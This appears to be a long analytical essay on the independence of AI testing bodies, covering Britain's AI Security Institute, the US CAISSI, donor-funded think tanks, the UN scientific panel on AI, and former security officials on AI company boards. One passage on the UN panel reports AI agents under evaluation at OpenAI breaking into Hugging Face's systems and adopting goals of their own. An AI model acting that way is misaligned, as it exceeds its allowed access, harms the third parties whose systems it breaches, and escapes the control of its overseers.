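His successor, Henry de Zoete, has no such background, and his ties are to politicians and business. De Zoete was the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when he led the work of setting up the institute. Before that, he advised a Conservative education secretary and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). The UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says he has invested in over a hundred start-ups but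 does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any of them creates a conflict of interest.

De Zoete was still in charge at the end of November 2026. The institute calls him and Nate Burnikell its directors in its introduction to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnikell, whose formal title is chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant who worked in the original taskforce. The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

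The security tie is part of the director's job, whoever holds it. When the institute advertised the job in June 2026, it split the leadership between two people of equal rank: a chief research officer, who runs the science, and the director, who runs policy, operations and national security work, including relations with the intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*, also requires the director to win the cooperation of AI companies "while maintaining independence and public trust", but does not explain how.

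The number of the institute's roughly 200 staff who come from intelligence work is not public. The New York Times describes employees drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the national security community, while its technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profits. If that is accurate, former security officials mostly do not run the tests, but they may still have a say in which tests to run and which results to publish.

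### The United States: three names and no permanent director

The American institute began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the standards body that once published the NSA's suspect random number generator. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It took its present name, CAISSI, after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

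The 2025 change gave the centre a new role as well as a new name. It became the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, according to a presentation by NIST (2025). The Department of Commerce told the centre to develop tests with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, among others. It also told the centre to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The department's own description therefore shows an institutional conflict of interest, because a body that promotes an industry's interests abroad has a reason to avoid announcing that the industry's products are dangerous.

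In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. Citing anonymous sources, the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that the White House had forced him out and that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. According to Mitchell's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

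Burns's recent job at Anthropic is a fair reason for caution about a role overseeing tests of the company's models. But if that were the only concern, the administration could have kept Burns away from those tests, so the dispute with Anthropic is plausibly part of the explanation, though no official has confirmed this.

The department instead appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason for his resignation. Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director while continuing to lead NIST, according to CyberScoop. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

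### The halt to publication and the White House's role

The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May 2026. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), by June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick about the missing leadership and reports. Khanna (2026) was particularly concerned that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

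On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the report and cited a senior Commerce official, who said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

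In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to answer informally to an office of the White House. The story, carried by ABC News, relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. That would be fairly thin evidence on its own, but The Information had already heard much the same from people inside the administration who were defending the arrangement, or at least had no obvious wish to discredit it. Both sets of sources agree that the White House has taken a larger part in running the centre, though it is much less certain how far its instructions go.

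Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's findings, or tone them down to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could give the tiny office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, because an office can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to contradict it.

The order of events gives the critics some support. Lutnick invited the White House officials in about April, the month Burns lost his job, and the reported halt to publication followed within about two months. By November the centre still had $10 million a year, so the hoped-for money had not arrived. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which conflicts with the assumption that AI companies simply want weak testers.

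The halt is hard to explain as a favour to American companies, because a report on the failings of a Chinese model would help them. A general preference for secrecy is a better explanation. The risk of helping attackers may justify leaving out technical details, but not silence about whether the centre has tested a model.

No public document shows that anyone altered a CAISSI finding, but the administration has made it difficult to look for one. CAISSI has a role in a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, and Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework's documents. The government reached an agreement with the group in September, but in November the national cyber director's office refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *Democrats press White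 House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress had been pressing for the same framework in October. The White House responded to specific questions about CAISSI from the Associated Press with a general statement about American leadership and a forthcoming report on risks.

Two senators, one from each party, also wrote about AI safety that autumn. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they addressed their letter to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had just put in charge of AI policy. They apparently did not consider the Commerce Department the right department to ask.

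### What an outsider could use to judge independence

| | AISI, Britain | CAISSI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Line of command | Cabinet Office, since the reorganisation of July 2026 | Commerce Department on paper, with White House officials reportedly helping to manage it |
| Security ties through staff and partners | A GCHQ official as interim director in 2025–26; work with Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office | Joint work on tests with defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
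| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Publication | Continues, though much research stays private | Stopped, reportedly on the administration's orders |

Britain, like the United States, has moved its institute closer to the head of government. From August 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and reported directly to him in that role. She is now the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ilott, the institute's founding director, leads the taskforce, whose purpose includes using AI for economic growth. The main difference is that the British government announced these arrangements on its website, while outsiders learned of the American ones from the press.

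The British move also created an institutional conflict. According to the official fact sheet, the Cabinet Office is now responsible both for the institute and for spreading the use of AI through the civil service. The old technology department had a similar conflict because it also promoted AI.

Even a clear organisation chart would not show the pressure that the British institute can face from a foreign government and AI companies. The institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access after 17 days. The institute therefore has some reason to avoid offending the US government and the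 companies.

An institute's budget is a better measure of its ability than of its independence. The British institute gets roughly eight times as much funding as CAISI and can afford over 100 technical staff. A small budget can make a tester dependent, because it has to borrow expertise from agencies or companies with their own interests. But the state can also take more away from a well-funded tester.

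The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, shows how this can work without a line of command. The charity relies heavily on public money, including £100 million announced in 2024. In 2025 its employees alleged that Kyle, the minister who renamed the AI Security Institute, had threatened to withdraw funding unless it did more defence research. That August its leaders agreed to "step up" defence and national security work and build closer board-level relations with those communities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They called this their duty at a time of national need, and promised to continue working on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims or interested their other funders.

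The threat is an allegation, but the government's demand and the institute's agreement are public. Kyle could instruct the AI Security Institute but had to persuade the Turing Institute, and he got much of what he wanted from both. An outsider who checked only whether a minister had formal power to give orders would have judged the Turing Institute independent.

Security backgrounds are a poor guide to how an institute behaves. An intelligence official has led Britain's institute, yet it publishes far more than its American counterpart. In the American case, the known dispute over a director's past concerned an AI company. Outsiders can use a security background to decide which findings to examine more carefully, such as those about surveillance, but not to predict what the findings will be.

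Publication is the most useful of the four, because outsiders can examine what is published and see when it stops. America's car-safety regulator, for comparison, crash-tests cars, analyses the results and shares the data with the public. The British institute partly meets that standard. It released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model too dangerous for general release, six days after the company announced it, and it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking abilities and published the comparison with Western models, the sort of work CAISSI has stopped sharing.

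But the British institute shares some of its research only with selected government agencies and companies, and readers cannot tell whether the published part is representative. The published research is also better evidence of independence from companies than from the state, because a fault in an American chatbot does little harm to a British minister. A report on a serious fault in an AI system that the Cabinet Office had bought for the civil service would be much stronger evidence of independence from the state. Short of that, the institute could list every model it tests and give a reason for each result it withholds, so that readers could at least see when a report was missing.

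## Investigations of think tanks, fellowships and their funders

No minister answers to a legislature for a think tank or a foundation, so anyone investigating whether rich donors shape AI policy through them has to piece together the evidence from outside. Journalists and politicians have been trying to do this since at least 2022, mostly in the United States. They have found many ties, but have had much more trouble showing what effect those ties had on policy.

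### From a grant to a policy

Investigators draw on four main kinds of material:

- Grant databases, which some funders publish, show who paid whom and how much, but often give only a line or two about the purpose.
- Freedom-of-information requests produce contracts and appointment papers from public bodies. They do not reach a private foundation's files.
- Leaked recordings capture what people said when they did not expect an audience, though the leaker chooses which meeting outsiders hear.
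- Career histories show who worked where, and when.

Together, these records often suggest a chain of events in which a donor funds an institute, its people go to work for the government, and the government adopts a policy that the donor favours. The obvious conclusion is that the donor bought the policy.

A donor can fund an institute whose researchers go on to work for the government, and officials can adopt the policy the institute favours, without the money having changed the outcome. A donor who worries about AI will look for researchers who already share the worry. Officials may hire those researchers because few other people know the subject, and may adopt the policy for their own reasons. To show that the money changed the outcome, an investigator would need evidence, which is rare, that somebody's position shifted after the grant or that officials would have chosen differently without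 the institute's people.

But donors can have influence without giving instructions, as the CIA could in the 1950s, because officials are more likely to hear from researchers who have donor funding. The claim that money amplifies a view is therefore much easier to support than the claim that it dictates one.

In most of the American cases the donor is Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's members fear a catastrophe caused by AI. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show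 how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Critics can therefore point to a possible financial motive as well as an ideological one.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. That December, Politico reported, based partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the response of RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, that RAND does research on important topics and then shares it.

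Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 about RAND's role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz cited three pieces of evidence. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. And the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

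A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ over how much RAND wrote, but according to both it helped, so the link between institute and policy is unusually well documented. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing. RAND may already have been advising the White House by then, so he could have been recommending measures that he knew were in the draft.

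Cruz put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 at $16 million, which is consistent with the funder's own records. They list a gift of $10.5 million that followed one in April 2023, which would have been about $5.5 million if Cruz's total is right. The larger gift went to a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Only the research fund sounds much like advice on an AI order, though the training programme could also have supported people who worked on it.

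The same entry leaves the spending to Matheny's discretion, which makes it less likely that the donor ordered a particular policy. But the donor was then relying on Matheny's judgement, and he had a reason to keep the donor's confidence. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million in May 2025, and Open Philanthropy lists another $6 million, which Matheny gave to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. When he testified, Alstott directed what appears to be the same centre. These later gifts cannot have paid for work on the 2023 order, though a suspicious reader might regard them as a reward.

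Cruz's account of the personal ties is less reliable. In September 2024, he told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. His source was an Anthropic announcement from September 2023, but Matheny appears to have stepped down that December to avoid conflicts of interest over policy.

If so, Cruz had the tense wrong, but the correction does not help RAND much, because in October 2023 RAND was helping to write rules for AI companies while its chief executive was a trustee of one of them. If Matheny took part in that advice, he had a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, whatever his motives. Cruz asks in his letter how large a part Matheny took, but does not establish it.

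Cruz also mentioned Tasha McCauley, a researcher attached to RAND who had been on OpenAI's board. She would be an unlikely agent for the company, because she lost her seat after the board tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of the letter's footnotes cites a news story about former directors warning against self-regulation at OpenAI. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own it, though an investor's foundation may share the investor's interests.

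The donor's supposed benefit is also uncertain. The order burdened companies such as Anthropic with reporting duties. Cruz argued that it would protect established companies, presumably because newcomers would find the rules harder to comply with. Regulation can have that effect, but Cruz gave no evidence that this order had done so or that anyone at RAND intended it to.

In the rest of the letter, Cruz accuses RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor social media. The records behind this claim include two Department of Homeland Security contracts, from 2021 and 2022, for research on false and misleading information. The contracts are real state ties, but they show only that the department bought research, not that RAND had anybody's posts removed. Cruz wrote the letter less than eight weeks before a presidential election and attacked the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, several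 times in it. It is best read as a campaign document, though its footnotes are useful.

### CSET and the personnel act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for jobs that are hard to fill. The home institution usually keeps paying the specialist's salary and benefits, so a person can legally work in the White House while on a university's payroll.

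Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom-of-information law and published in April 2026 describe one such case. Before he ran RAND, Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While holding senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, he used the act to hire Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

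Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers bore the cost of the presidential adviser, and Georgetown was in effect running the payroll. Without it, the donor-funded university would have been subsidising the adviser.

*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), relaying another Politico investigation, reports that in an earlier case Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked in the White House science office. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff, and other staff had similar arrangements. Schmidt was a heavy investor in AI companies. In this case private money did support people doing public work, and the conflict of interest does not depend on guesses about anyone's loyalties.

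The connections in Buchanan's case are looser. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan then became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 asking it to keep export controls in place.

Anthropic's letter came after Biden had left office, so it is evidence that the company liked the policy but not that it had asked Buchanan for it. The government also had a clear reason of its own for the restrictions, which was to slow China's progress in AI. Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since American AI companies gain when Chinese rivals cannot buy the best chips, but many people with no shares in Anthropic also wanted the restrictions. The Examiner reports no request to Buchanan from Moskovitz, his foundation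 or Anthropic. It also accepts that the ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. His statement is a good reply to the suggestion that he was secretly working for someone else, and nothing in the reported documents contradicts it. It does not fully answer the worry about loyalty, because someone can obey every rule and still have a conflict of interest, and Buchanan was on leave from Georgetown, where he had colleagues to return to.

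In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally from those shares. But the charity has a financial interest in Anthropic as long as it holds them, since it will have more to give away if the company does well.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with AI expertise in government offices and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Cruz's letter to RAND says that Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

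Matheny's career is the best evidence that these organisations form a network. He founded CSET, recruited one of its senior people into the White House, took over RAND and helped to govern Horizon, and the same donor supported all three organisations. This can be explained without a conspiracy. The field was small, one foundation was willing to fund much of it, and a government short of expertise hired from the people available. Officials may still have heard one group's fears far more often than anyone else's.

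In other 2024 letters, sent to federal agencies, Cruz argued that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from the inside. One could test this by checking whether the bills or draft rules of offices that took fellows diverged from those of similar offices that did not. A list of placements cannot show this influence, because an office already worried about AI is more likely to want a fellow who shares that worry.

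Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's leading AI staff went on to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies were rewarding officials for favours, since more of the staff might then have joined companies. However, a think tank job can depend on the same donors as the fellowship did.

### Gladstone AI and the State Department

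In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small consulting firm, warned in a report that advanced AI posed serious risks to American national security. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had commissioned the work in October 2022 for $250,000, according to VentureBeat. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 government employees, experts and staff of leading AI companies for the report.

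Mark Beall, one of the three co-authors, had previously headed AI policy at the Defense Department and was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024. He then left to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise unlimited sums but cannot give them to candidates). It launched on the day the report came out. Beall said it had secured its first funding and planned to raise millions of dollars more.

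Gladstone's co-founder Jeremie Harris said the department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", and that the firm had taken no outside funding and was not affiliated with anyone who had a stake in the result. He added that Beall's fund was entirely separate and that Gladstone had no say in when it launched.

Harris's statement covers the firm's money but not the plans of the report's co-author, Beall. Someone about to raise money for a campaign on AI risk benefits from an official-looking report that the risk is severe. If Beall was planning the fund while still working on the report, he had a conflict of interest, and the department and readers should have known about it. The public facts do not show when he began planning or that the fund affected any finding. A former defence official who thought the danger was urgent could have written the same report and then decided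 to campaign on it.

Some critics instead objected to the authors' beliefs. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that another co-author, Edouard Harris, had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI system that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal. On Rodwin's account, such an opinion is not a conflict of interest, and it is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Some online commenters made the more useful complaint that the report's survey of AI workers was unrepresentative, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote the report.

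In this case too, the link between institute and policy is incomplete. Commissioning a report does not mean that a department has adopted its recommendations, and Beall himself said that Congress still had to pass a first law.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first brief, announced in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared on 21 September 2026. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

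Four days later the British news outlet Byline Times accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The story's headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), makes the UN's response sound like an admission of wrongdoing.

The word "conflicts" has a fairly mild meaning in the UN's rules. The resolution that founded the panel (UN General Assembly, 2025) required candidates to disclose "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence", and to keep doing so once appointed. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel likewise tells members to disclose interests that "could create a conflict of interest". Under these rules a member can declare a conflict and still serve. An acknowledgement of "conflicts", quoted in a headline as a single word, could therefore mean that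 the panel's work was compromised, or only that members had disclosed their interests as required.

The June 2025 draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. In the final version, governments made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. The final rule is much stronger for conflicts that a candidate recognises. It is less explicit about the kind of ties that newspapers tend to find, which a candidate considers harmless but a reasonable outsider would not.

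*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed prospective members' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. The public has not been able to assess those declarations. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report. The panel's report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund originating in technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions.

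Tucker and his co-authors stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They wanted the AI panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps its members' disclosure forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel's founders had left such matters open. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that did not specify who would set the panel's rules of procedure.

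Tucker and his colleagues followed their own advice by disclosing in their article that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website publishing the article had received Omidyar funding. Readers can consider these facts and still find the argument sound.

The panel also has state ties. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. However, the UN states that its officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line.

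Bengio's other roles show how ties can accumulate. In 2025 the British government gave a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, an AI institute he founded, because he was chairing a government-commissioned report on AI safety and needed staff for it. He also sits on the advisory board of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It supports his own project at his non-profit, LawZero, with a grant of up to £697,756. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026, the government replied that the board had no role in choosing grants, but did not answer the part of the question about declared interests and recusal. Kahl, who assembled this record, makes no allegation against Bengio and regards the gaps as questions for the institutions. He argues that each body checks its own decision, and nobody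 has to show that they considered the roles together.

The panel's findings cannot show whether it is independent, because critics could take mild findings as a sign of capture and harsh ones as scaremongering. The September brief criticised OpenAI, finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods could lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. A panel protecting the company would presumably have been gentler. But an investor in a rival company might welcome such a report, and some critics think that donors want alarming findings because alarm creates demand for more safety work.

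### The accusers and their own ties

The same method also applies to organisations that want lighter rules. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that Simone Coxe, a major donor to the Searchlight Institute, sat on its previously undisclosed board. The institute has urged Democrats to go easier on AI, and Coxe had a stake in Nvidia, which designs AI chips and could benefit from the institute's proposals. As with the evidence against RAND, an interest and a matching opinion do not show that one caused the other. However, RAND's donor lists its gifts on a public website, while Searchlight had not disclosed its board.

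Interested parties also promote stories about donors. According to Semafor, allies of the "accelerationists", who want AI development to move faster, "went to work in the media" to point out where effective altruists had influenced Democrats. A story promoted this way can still be true, but the choice of targets may be lopsided.

The argument became much more intense after 8 September 2026, when Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon announced his resignation with a warning about AI that spread widely online. Two investigations published that month reached opposite conclusions about who was manipulating whom.

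Two investigations published in 2026 came from sources with a side in the dispute over AI safety. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* is an unsigned article from the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. Mike Benz, who founded the group, was a State Department official in Trump's first administration, which is a state tie by the foundation's own standards. Tyler Johnston wrote *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* for the newsletter Model Republic. He also founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies.

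| Investigation | Documented | Insinuated |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Freedom Online, on Aviv Ovadya | He proposed limits on Trump's Facebook account in 2021 and joined an OpenAI advisory committee in 2023 | AI safety continues a campaign of political censorship |
| Foundation for Freedom Online, on METR | METR works with RAND, which gets over half its money from the US government | METR is an instrument of the state |
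| Johnston, on the backlash | Accounts with ties to AI companies, political funds and the White House posted heavily | The backlash was largely an organised industry campaign |

Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, is the foundation's main example of a person who moved from policing speech to governing AI. The foundation itself describes his 2021 proposals as alternatives to simply banning Trump or restoring his account. They included a seven-day delay before publication and limits on how often he could post. Facebook had already suspended Trump, so some of these measures would have let him say more than he could at the time. They were still intrusive, and a reader may fairly dislike them, but they have little bearing on tests of whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack.

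The foundation also treats an article Ovadya wrote for the *Journal of Democracy* as significant, because the journal has links to the National Endowment for Democracy, the open successor to the CIA's covert funding. Writing for a journal is a very weak tie, since it involves no chain of command and any payment would be small.

The point about METR and RAND has a different problem, which is that the size of an organisation's state tie does not show which way the state influences its views. By September 2026, the Trump administration ran the federal government, which supplied over half of RAND's money. The White House was sharing a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. If federal money made RAND obedient, it should have been making RAND less worried about AI.

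Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X (formerly Twitter). He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety groups, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. They included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that METR deserves suspicion. All nine increased sharply after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future, which the AI industry supports.

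This is good evidence that people with an interest in weak regulation helped to spread the criticism, but much weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for accounts that were already pushing the story, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties. Thousands of people reacting separately to a famous resignation would also be likely to produce a sudden rise in criticism. Shared scripts or payments would be better evidence of a campaign. Johnston also reports that several prolific critics had no known links to the industry, that a few were on the left, and that AI safety groups have plenty of money for publicity themselves, all of which count against his case.

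The accusations continued through the autumn. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political funds, charities and research groups. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, though his role then is very weak evidence about a student's article in 2026. Three weeks later, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies to restrain them. The funding alone does not show which account is right, since the same donor invested in Anthropic and funded a think tank that helped to write rules for it.

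## Former officials on company boards, military contracts, and how users reacted

AI companies have state ties of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put a former head of the NSA on its board in 2024, and Anthropic formed a council of former defence and intelligence officials a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI signed a contract with the department, and some people deleted ChatGPT from their phones. The deletions provide some evidence of how people acted, whereas most evidence about trust in AI organisations comes from polls.

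### A former NSA director at OpenAI

Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined OpenAI's board of directors on 13 June 2024. Until that February he had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks.

OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as its reason for appointing Nakasone to its board. It wanted to protect the supercomputers that train its models, the data customers entrust to it, and its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief could copy. It also hoped he would help it learn how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks. He immediately joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee.

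Edward Snowden, who had exposed the NSA's surveillance in 2013, responded the next day: "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products." He added that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director, and called the choice a betrayal of everyone's rights (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). He did not name the reason, but presumably meant surveillance.

Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so he knew Nakasone's work well but was hardly a neutral judge of it. The article also mentions a different complaint from former senior employees such as Jan Leike, that OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety. Appointing Nakasone did little to address that complaint, because someone who is very good at keeping intruders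 out of a network doesn't necessarily know how to tell whether a model will deceive its users.

Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone would pass anything to the NSA, his old agency. Surveillance law already lets the NSA compel American companies to hand over some foreigners' messages, with or without a friendly board member. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal its models also has good reason to appoint someone who spent years fighting those services.

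But OpenAI's own list of reasons contains a conflict of interest, though that is a much less serious charge than betrayal. As with the hypothetical officer hired to guard a company's servers, the conflict concerns protecting customers' data rather than model weights, because the NSA might want the data. As a director, Nakasone may have to help decide how hard OpenAI should resist a government demand for it.

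Nakasone's position has become more important since then. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it and can replace its directors at any time. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed Nakasone as one of the foundation's eight directors. Under the 2025 arrangements, all of them except the chair of the safety committee also joined the company's board, though one more was due to leave that board within a year.

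The safety committee can delay or stop the release of a model. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, counted four members, including Nakasone, and the researcher Paul Christiano has joined since. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the decisions that Nakasone, a former NSA director, helps to make.

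### Anthropic's advisory council

Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, with eleven members from both political parties. They included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, who had run cybersecurity at the NSA; and Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary in Trump's first administration. Two former senators and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons were also members.

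The council's job is to help Anthropic find and develop "high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, in fields including intelligence analysis. Members also help the company work with public bodies and develop standards for responsible use. Anthropic had already built special Claude models for national security customers and had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department to develop prototypes. It was also offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

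The two companies gave nearly opposite reasons for bringing in former officials. OpenAI presented Nakasone as protection for itself and its customers, while Anthropic openly wanted help in serving the state. Anthropic's reason creates less of a personal conflict of interest, though it sounds worse to anyone who dislikes military AI. Cohen's old loyalties and his task on the council both give him reason to make Claude useful to intelligence agencies, and nobody has asked him to judge whether Claude is safe. Anthropic as an institution does have a conflict, since it decides whether its models are safe enough to release and also wants to sell them to armed forces.

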